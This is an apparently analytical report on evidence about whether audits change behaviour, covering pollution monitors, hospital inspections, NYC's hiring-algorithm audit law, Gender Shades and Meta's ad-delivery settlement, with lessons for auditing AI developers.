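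Local governments may also be able to turn off an air pollution monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a way to detect this by testing whether monitors tend to shut down when a county expects bad air. Auditors in other fields could similarly look for records missing from times when they would have been embarrassing.

Surprise inspections don't necessarily produce lasting improvement either. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them unannounced. A team led by Michael Barnett compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage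 points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions during inspection weeks. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.22 points. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

The hospitals couldn't prepare for a particular date, but the staff knew once the inspectors arrived. They apparently gave better care for a week and then went back to normal. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* acknowledges that nobody knows what the staff did differently, and the researchers saw no significant change in the infections and other safety measures they tracked. Accreditation may also have slower benefits. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that didn't. But some of these studies compared hospitals by how well they complied, and the hospitals that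 complied well may simply have been better run.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and run the pollution controls properly only then. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen first responded to their findings by recalling the cars for a software update, which it presented as a solution. The company admitted what it had done only after California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. If the regulator had accepted the recall as proof of a repair, the cheating might have lasted much longer.

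A score can also rise because the inspectors become more generous. Many American cities make restaurants display a hygiene grade. The legal scholar Daniel Ho reported in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which left diners with little to compare. If 90 points earn an A, an inspector who has counted 89 might add one to avoid an argument with the owner.

The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose after Los Angeles restaurants began to display grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Ho and two colleagues later re-examined the result with more data. They argued that admissions fell because a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised them before the grades came in, and they found no evidence that grading had reduced illness.

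### What separated real effects from reported ones

In the stronger studies, researchers had a measurement that the people under examination couldn't produce themselves, such as a hole dug in the road or a satellite reading. Repeating the original measurement can be enough. In Gujarat, engineers took the same readings in the same places as the auditors, which worked because the auditors were misreporting their readings. Repeating the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars would have failed, because they were programmed to pass it. An evaluator who repeats a developer's own test can catch a false report of the score, but needs different questions to find out whether the developer has tuned the model to the test.

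The Gujarat experiment can't show whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays, because the researchers changed both, and added back-checks, at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee. Back-checks would achieve little if the plant could still replace a strict auditor the next year, and an auditor assigned at random still can't take measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But that comparison wasn't part of the randomised design, so another change at the same time may explain the jump.

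Assigning an auditor may not be enough to keep it independent if the two sides can do other business together. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities whose pollution monitors are run by firms that the cities didn't choose. Some cities signed other contracts with their assigned firm, and pollution readings fell around the time of signing. As its title indicates, the paper favours the explanation that these cities captured their monitors, though the air could in principle have become cleaner. A rule about who pays for an AI audit would miss such arrangements unless it also covered consulting work and other contracts.

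Surprise seems to matter most when people can switch good conduct on and off. Olken's villagers knew for months that auditors were coming, and the audits still worked, because a road built with too little gravel still has too little when the auditors arrive. Dirty air blows away by the next day, so a later inspection would miss it. AI systems have both lasting and easily changed parts. A model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, but a developer can change the filters around it in minutes, so an announced test of the filters is weak evidence of how they are set the following month.

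Penalties also shaped the results. In Gujarat, only the plants that faced severe penalties cleaned up much. In Indonesia, prosecutions of village officials were rare, but a village head could lose an election. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years. Voters knew the findings because the auditors read them out in public. If only the developer sees an AI audit, the public can't apply this kind of pressure.

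### Where the comparison with AI is weak

All these studies relied on a measure that both sides could accept. An engineer can weigh gravel, and a plant manager who disputes a soot reading can ask for another. Catastrophic AI risks have no such measure. If an independent tester repeats a developer's questions about growing viruses and gets the same score, the match shows only that the developer reported the score honestly, not that the score tracks the danger. Gujarat's plants also faced limits set by the government, whereas frontier developers largely set their own.

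Another problem is that there are only a handful of frontier developers. It took hundreds of plants, villages and firms to detect these effects, and even 13,251 workplaces left some doubt about the federal inspections. Researchers could still randomise within a company, for example by drawing lots to decide which outside group tests which model, or which safeguards get a second test after release. They would learn something about the quality of the testing, but much less about whether scrutiny makes the whole company more careful, because the same managers would be responsible for the tested and untested models.

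Better incentives may also improve AI audits less than they improved audits in Gujarat. Many auditors there seem not to have taken the readings at all, so there was a lot to improve. A back-check would do less to improve the work of an AI evaluator who already runs the tests properly. Random assignment would also be more expensive, because a new evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

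The comparison is closer for AI systems that make many similar decisions about people. If software screens job applicants, researchers can count how many people it rejects from each group, repeat the count a year later, and compare employers that were audited with employers that weren't. Rejection rates could also change because the pool of applicants changed, so researchers would need to take the same care over which employers were audited and why.

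## What happens when a law requires audits: New York City's hiring rule

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city applied it to all employers at once, so, unlike in Gujarat, there is no unaudited group for comparison. But researchers have counted the audits, read them and interviewed the people who carried them out, and a state watchdog has examined how the city enforces the law.

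### What an employer has to do

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or other AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion, such as a program that scores CVs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote rules that limit this phrase to three situations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026): the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

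Suppose two firms lease the same program for scoring CVs. At one, the score counts for 40 per cent of the decision and two interviews count for 30 per cent each, so the law applies. At the other, the score also counts for 40 per cent, but a single interview counts for 60 per cent, so the law doesn't apply. Each firm decides for itself which of these weightings describes its hiring process.

An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor check the tool every year. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, as disability law may. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law leaves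 unclear whether each system, applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation. The vendor that built the software has no duties under the law, even though most employers lease their tools.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but doesn't have to look at age or disability.

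US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 has reason to worry about a federal discrimination case. Under Local Law 144, the same employer has met its audit duty once it posts the figure. The city sets no minimum ratio, doesn't require employers to fix or drop a biased tool, and keeps no central register of audits. Its theory was that candidates would use the published figures to choose where to apply, so employers would want fairer tools.

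The calculation can also miss important bias. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Equal shares of men and women could score above the median while nearly all of the top 5 per cent were men, and the employer may interview only those top scorers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

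### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as if they were looking for a job. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

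The students counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even trained searchers struggled to tell the audits from privacy statements and diversity reports. One employer had posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

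Wright and colleagues argue that the other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have posted their audits where nobody would think to look. Others may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Employers may also have been evasive, either by describing their hiring process so that the law would not apply or by keeping an audit private because they disliked the result.

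Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they don't know how many the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, which could be true of all 23.

### Why the published results looked so good

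Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct. These contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have published only the results they liked.

Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of the employers with good results publish them, but only five of those with bad results do, a reader of the 30 published audits would conclude that five in six tools pass the test, when only half do.

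Employers have a motive to do this. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. A posted ratio of 0.75 would give a plaintiff evidence for such a case. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that, before their study began, took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

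Interviews with auditors support the suspicion. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and its American partner Data & Society spoke to 17 auditors and other experts. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that some said clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. A person who had worked with a software vendor said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Other clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law. According to *Null Compliance*, interviewees also thought many, possibly most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Many of these people sell audits and would gain from a stricter law, but they had little reason to invent clients who hid their audits.

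Later evidence suggests that many bad results do get published. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, from 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

That is fairly close to what the first study found, although it counted individual ratios rather than audits and only nine of its 386 were low. A full audit table has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 per cent of full tables would contain at least one low ratio. Employers may still hide their worst audits, but the rarity of low ratios in the first study doesn't prove it. The 116 audits came from only 31 organisations, so a few frank organisations could also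 account for many of the low figures.

### What the figures are worth

Even an honestly published ratio may be weak evidence about the employer that posted it. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. An auditor may also use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and about one report in six used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

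Missing information is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Suppose a tool advances 36 of 100 women and 40 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 24 per cent (36 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.43.

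Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information. On the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28 per cent. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which mostly removed Indigenous applicants from the tables.

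Auditors described similar problems. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that the arithmetic was easy but the data was hard to get, because vendors often held it and didn't want to share it. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Other clients argued that they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect such data. One auditor said that anybody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Some employers had asked another department of their own company to do the supposedly independent audit.

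In Gujarat, a dishonest auditor risked losing their certificate, and the reform added repeat measurements. New York's law has neither safeguard, so a false or careless audit may go unnoticed unless the city examines it.

### An agency that waited for complaints

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The enforcing agency had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper, though one company could account for several of them. The agency had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

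The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for a firm that sells these audits. They also explain that the agency took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audit results. The check could therefore catch a poor audit, but not an employer that had hidden one or had wrongly decided that the law didn't apply.

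For those employers, the city relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the right agency, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have helped much, because job applicants usually can't tell whether software was responsible for a rejection or how much weight the employer gave it. The Indonesian villagers who defended their wages at public meetings, by contrast, knew when they hadn't been paid.

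The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the agency had mostly looked at employers that came forward, and its complaints system lost most of the test calls. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more help from technical experts. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to commit to fully investigating the 17 violations it had just been told about.

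Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to start investigations on its own, but Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows proactive enforcement and the agency rarely uses it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, the city could improve enforcement without changing the law, although it would need to pay for the staff.

### Laws that ask for more than a posted figure

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. It also bans them from using AI in a discriminatory way, so an employer can't comply just by disclosing that its tool is biased (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

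The EU's Digital Services Act also requires yearly audits but avoids some of New York's problems. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the Act has required independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users since 2024. The European Commission names the companies that must comply, so a company can't excuse a missing audit by claiming the law doesn't cover it. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

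This makes it possible to compare what a platform promised with what the next auditor finds. But the reply is still a document, and the platform chooses and pays the auditor. A platform might promise to review harmful posts faster but never hire the extra staff. Researchers would learn more by checking whether each promise changed the product than by counting negative audit opinions.

### What has changed in New York

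The clearest change in practice is that some employers have stopped using the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but, because of the law, didn't use it for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

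When an employer drops its hiring software to avoid an audit, the law helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased. If they are more biased, applicants are worse off and nobody would know, because the law doesn't require audits of human decisions. Without the audit, there may also be no bias figure for the software to compare with the recruiters' decisions.

Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that their clients had changed in other ways. They said that preparing for an audit made companies record what their AI systems did and gave staff outside the technical team a say in how to use them. Several clients that had at first denied bias came to accept that they had a problem. This is some evidence that even a weak law can start useful work inside a company. However, the auditors often sold advice on such work, and some found it more profitable than the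 audits, so they had a reason to think well of it. The interviews also can't show whether the software later treated applicants more equally.

Comparing successive audits should help answer that, but so far it hasn't. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used newer data but gave no version number for the tool, so a better ratio might reflect a repair or just a different set of applicants. Several employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures for anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

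There is good evidence that the law produced audits, and some evidence that it changed how a few employers hire. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study would be more useful here if it also covered applicants the tools rejected, including those who applied to employers that never posted an audit.

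## Whether public audits get companies to fix their algorithms

New York's lawmakers expected published figures to push employers towards fairer software, but employers commissioned the audits and could often keep bad results private. Academics and journalists also audit companies without being asked, and they name the companies when they publish the results. In a few cases, someone later measured whether the company had fixed the fault.

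### The test that named three companies

In 2017, several technology companies sold software that guessed from a photo whether a person was male or female. Buyers couldn't easily tell whether it worked equally well for everyone, because the standard test photos mostly showed people with lighter skin. In one US government collection, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of the people, so a product could have got every one of them wrong and still scored over 95 per cent.

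For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist graded each person's skin type. The portraits should have been fairly easy for the software because the poses and lighting varied little.

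Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three mislabelled fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM. Worse photos from some of the African parliaments might have explained the gap, but it was about as large in the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and consistent and included people with light and dark skin.

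The auditors followed a procedure from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before disclosing it publicly. In December 2017, they sent the three companies the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times named the companies in February 2018. When Buolamwini presented the study at a conference two weeks later, she included results for a new version of IBM's software. Microsoft and Face++ released new versions about six months after the private notice.

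*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the updated products on the same portraits in August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
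| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies cut their error rates for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft and Face++ nearly eliminated these errors, while IBM roughly halved them.

### How much the re-test proves

In the 2018 re-test, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had errors like those of the three named companies a year earlier. General progress in face software should have reached them too, so it is a less likely explanation for the named companies' improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The improvement was largest for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because those women had the most errors left to remove.

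The comparison still falls well short of an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as much. There were only five companies, and the ones named in the first audit weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had reached Kairos too. According to Biometric Update, its chief executive later said the research had inspired a new algorithm that the company released that October. If an audit also leads companies it didn't name to improve, a comparison like this one will understate its effect.

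Another weakness is that the re-test used the same portraits, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on those faces. Raji and Buolamwini write that nobody had shared the collection with the public or with any company before the re-test, although a footnote in the original paper invites readers to download it. Even without the download, a company could have rebuilt the test, because the portraits came from parliamentary websites and the paper explained how to do it.

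IBM made a real improvement to its software but described the problem as almost fixed. It rebuilt a version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

The repair also covered only one task, guessing someone's sex. Police forces mostly want software that can tell whether two photos show the same person. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 of these matching algorithms, from most of the industry. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. The wider problem had therefore persisted after a well-publicised repair, though the study can't show whether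 the three named companies had neglected matching.

IBM's attempt to train and test fairer software caused a new problem, because it assembled a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to this use. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had often cited the Gender Shades audit when they demanded such steps. But the companies acted more than two years after the audit, during mass protests against racism, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

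### When a court sets the target

Retraining the face software probably made it easier to sell, but Facebook's advertising had a fault that was more expensive to fix. A landlord can ask Facebook to show an advert to everyone in a city, but the software predicts who is likely to click and shows it mainly to them. Researchers ran pairs of adverts with identical targeting instructions and found that their audiences could differ sharply by race and sex.

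Facebook promised changes in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group. Outside researchers then tested Facebook's audience-selection tool for housing advertisers and found it still biased. The US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 and settled within a week. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists' audits with helping to inspire that settlement. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the legal maximum, though trivial for a company of its size. More importantly, it had to stop using the tool for housing adverts and build a system to make the audiences for those adverts more representative.

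The settlement defines success with a figure called variance. For each advert, the system compares the share of showings that each group received with the share it should have received, given how many adverts of any kind that group sees on Meta's platforms:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get half the showings but men get 40 per cent and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10 per cent, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. Among adverts with at least 1,000 showings, 81 per cent must have a variance by race of no more than 10 per cent.

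Every four months, the consulting firm Guidehouse checks whether Meta has met the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the government's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, so it could catch a mistake in the arithmetic. It would struggle to detect a false total, because it can't inspect the underlying data and doesn't run test adverts.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, placed 36 pairs of identical test adverts for things like hair products, golf and university courses. They aimed the adverts at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They declared one advert in each pair to be for housing, which switches on Meta's system for reducing discrimination. (They couldn't use real housing adverts, because advertisers have to declare those.)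 In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In the 18 pairs that measured sex, variance was usually under 5 per cent even without the system, so there was less to fix.

Only Meta knows the expected shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that the system had adjusted. Those adverts will tend to be close to their own average. The test shows that the system pulls very different adverts towards much the same audience, but the researchers had to assume that it was the right audience.

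Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no target. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advert three times under each label. Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience with no label, 55 to 60 per cent with a job or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label. Three runs of one advert are a small test, and Meta hadn't promised equal results. But the company and advert were the same each time, and Meta describes the system as the same, so the enforceable target is an obvious candidate explanation for the difference.

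Even where Meta meets the target, people may not see more housing adverts. Across all the pairs, an advert reached about 10 per cent fewer people with the system on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. A landlord with a fixed budget could end up with a more balanced audience in which fewer Black families saw the advert. This loss isn't inevitable, because Imana and colleagues reached more people from every group at a lower cost by splitting an advert's budget between groups.

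The target also leaves gaps that Meta could exploit. It counts showings, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives equal weight to every advert above a minimum size. In a large sample of political adverts, the biggest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all showings, so if housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most showings unadjusted and still comply. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

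In January 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Running the same pairs of adverts again now would show whether the improvement continued after the obligation ended.

### Cheap fixes and unwelcome rankings

Sometimes a company can remove a fault by dropping the feature. Twitter used to crop large photos automatically for its previews. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how a white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the researcher. Other users then posted their own test pictures, and built on or disputed each other's results. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think its tests missed the problem because people used the feature in ways the company hadn't anticipated.

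The pictures users shared can't show how often Twitter's cropping software favoured white faces, since users were more likely to share the worst examples. But in 2021, Twitter began to show ordinary photos in full on its phone apps. Anyone could check this fix by posting a photo, and Twitter lost very little by making it.

A study of German health insurers shows how much the cost of a repair affects whether companies make it. In *On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency*, Maass, Walter and colleagues (2018) scanned the websites of 152 insurers for weak security and for trackers, which are code that sends other companies data on what a visitor is reading. They published a ranking in December 2017, emailed every insurer about its results and scanned the sites again in February 2018. Half the emails mentioned the site's rank.

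Only 41 insurers replied. Some were grateful, while others claimed that the scan might be an illegal attack or a breach of copyright. Eight asked to be left out of future scans. Six of the nine insurers that complained had received the email mentioning their rank, and most had ranked poorly. The website still showed the last results of the insurers that opted out, with a note that they had done so, but the researchers could no longer measure whether those insurers improved.

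About 12 per cent of the sites improved, and most of those belonged to insurers that had never replied. Of the 12 insurers that had said they were open to changes, only four had made any. The total number of trackers rose from 411 to 439. Insurers were more willing to make changes that cost them nothing, such as automatically sending visitors to the encrypted version of the site, which ten of them started to do. One web design agency ran five of those ten sites. It also ran the site of an insurer that had threatened legal action and withdrawn from the scans, and the researchers found the same fix there when they checked the site manually.

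Maass and colleagues attribute four changes directly to their emails and suspect a partial influence on six more. They had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the ranking from routine maintenance. The EU's new privacy law seems to have achieved more than the ranking did. Between February and August 2018, when the law took effect, 19 sites removed all their trackers, compared with two in the earlier period, although the later period was longer and one association ran ten of the 19 sites.

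### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for documented consequences of 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Journalists' audits had the most impact, and campaigners often got results through the courts. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, though Gender Shades was a prominent exception. Academics rarely demanded a specific change from the company they had tested.

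The ranking may overstate journalists' success. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic papers, but chose two of the most prominent news organisations to represent journalism. A fair comparison would include forgotten newspaper investigations. News organisations also tend to report what happened after a story, while an academic paper usually appears before anyone knows its effect.

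The paper's more useful finding is that an audit's goals, target and publicity seem to matter more than its timing or whether the auditor has a contract with the company. One of its examples is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit and set its scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. The company announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group had formally complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

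Naming a company and measuring its fault don't seem to be enough, since the German ranking did both and changed little. Few people had heard of the website that published it, whereas Gender Shades reached the public through the New York Times. Maass and colleagues suspect that a well-known consumer group or newspaper would have had more success. But publicity probably works best when the repair is cheap. Making face software more accurate improves the product, while an insurer that removes its trackers loses information it uses to sell policies. Where a repair would cost the company money, the larger changes came with a law or a court order. These are only a handful of cases, and researchers may have written about some of them because the company responded, so a fuller sample could show a different pattern.

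A repeat test is valuable whatever caused the change, because companies didn't report their repairs reliably. IBM overstated its repair, and the German insurer that threatened legal action made a repair without telling the researchers. Repeat tests needn't be expensive. The 72 adverts that Imana and colleagues used for their main test of Meta's system had a combined budget of $1,440.

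## Whether audits change how public agencies use AI

A public agency with faulty software doesn't lose customers to a rival, because a parent claiming childcare benefit, for example, has only one office to claim it from. But the agency does answer to public auditors, who choose their own subjects, are paid from public funds and publish what they find. This avoids the problem seen in Gujarat and under New York's hiring law, where organisations chose and paid their own auditors. Public auditors also often return a few years later to see what has changed. However, they can usually only recommend changes, and the agency decides whether to make them.

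### New York City's three recommendations

In February 2023, the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, reported on how New York City's agencies governed their own use of AI. His audit covered the city's child welfare, police, schools and buildings agencies from January 2019 to November 2022. City & State (2023), a political news outlet, reported that none of the four had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its AI tools. Only the child welfare agency kept detailed records. The buildings department said it didn't use AI itself, but it let approved inspectors use it to look for defects in building facades. According to the local newspaper The Forum, inspectors didn't have to report whether they had used it.

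DiNapoli recommended that the city adopt a single AI framework, identify gaps in its policies, and put policies in place to govern AI effectively. His office published a follow-up in August 2026. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all three recommendations by April.

The city's finished work is on documents and procedures, the two lowest steps of the ladder. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that the city has written definitions of AI and preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee, and started to develop a risk assessment. But some risk assessments are done on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so an agency with a risky tool can apparently decline one.

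The city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for handling the public's concerns. The technology office also hasn't finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The auditors found that people still disagreed about what counts as AI, despite the existing definitions.

The unfinished items seem harder because they would limit what other agencies can do. The technology office can write a definition by itself, but under a compulsory approval process it might have to tell the police that they can't use a tool. A complaints process would need someone to investigate each complaint and persuade the agency to act on it. The reported progress doesn't include any tool that an agency repaired or withdrew, although the auditors were examining governance and may not have looked for one.

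It isn't clear how much of the progress came from the audit. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation published a plan with 37 actions eight months after DiNapoli's report, according to its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). But ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and many governments were writing AI guidance in 2023 without an auditor telling them to. The largest change may come from the City Council, which passed laws in 2025 requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of agencies' tools and set up a complaints process. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. City Hall said that summer that the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions.

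The same technology office did less in response to another audit. In December, the New York City Comptroller (2025), a separate official from DiNapoli, reported on MyCity, an online portal for city services that had cost over $100 million. The auditors found that its AI chatbot didn't consistently give accurate information. The technology office disagreed with every recommendation and chose not to make any changes.

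### What a record number of tools shows

The city answered DiNapoli's follow-up by pointing out that its March 2026 annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies had become more open, were using more tools, or had started to count things they used to leave out.

Suppose the city's agencies use 100 tools and report 40 of them. Three years later, they use 300 and report 90. The number reported has more than doubled, but the share of tools the public can see has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent.

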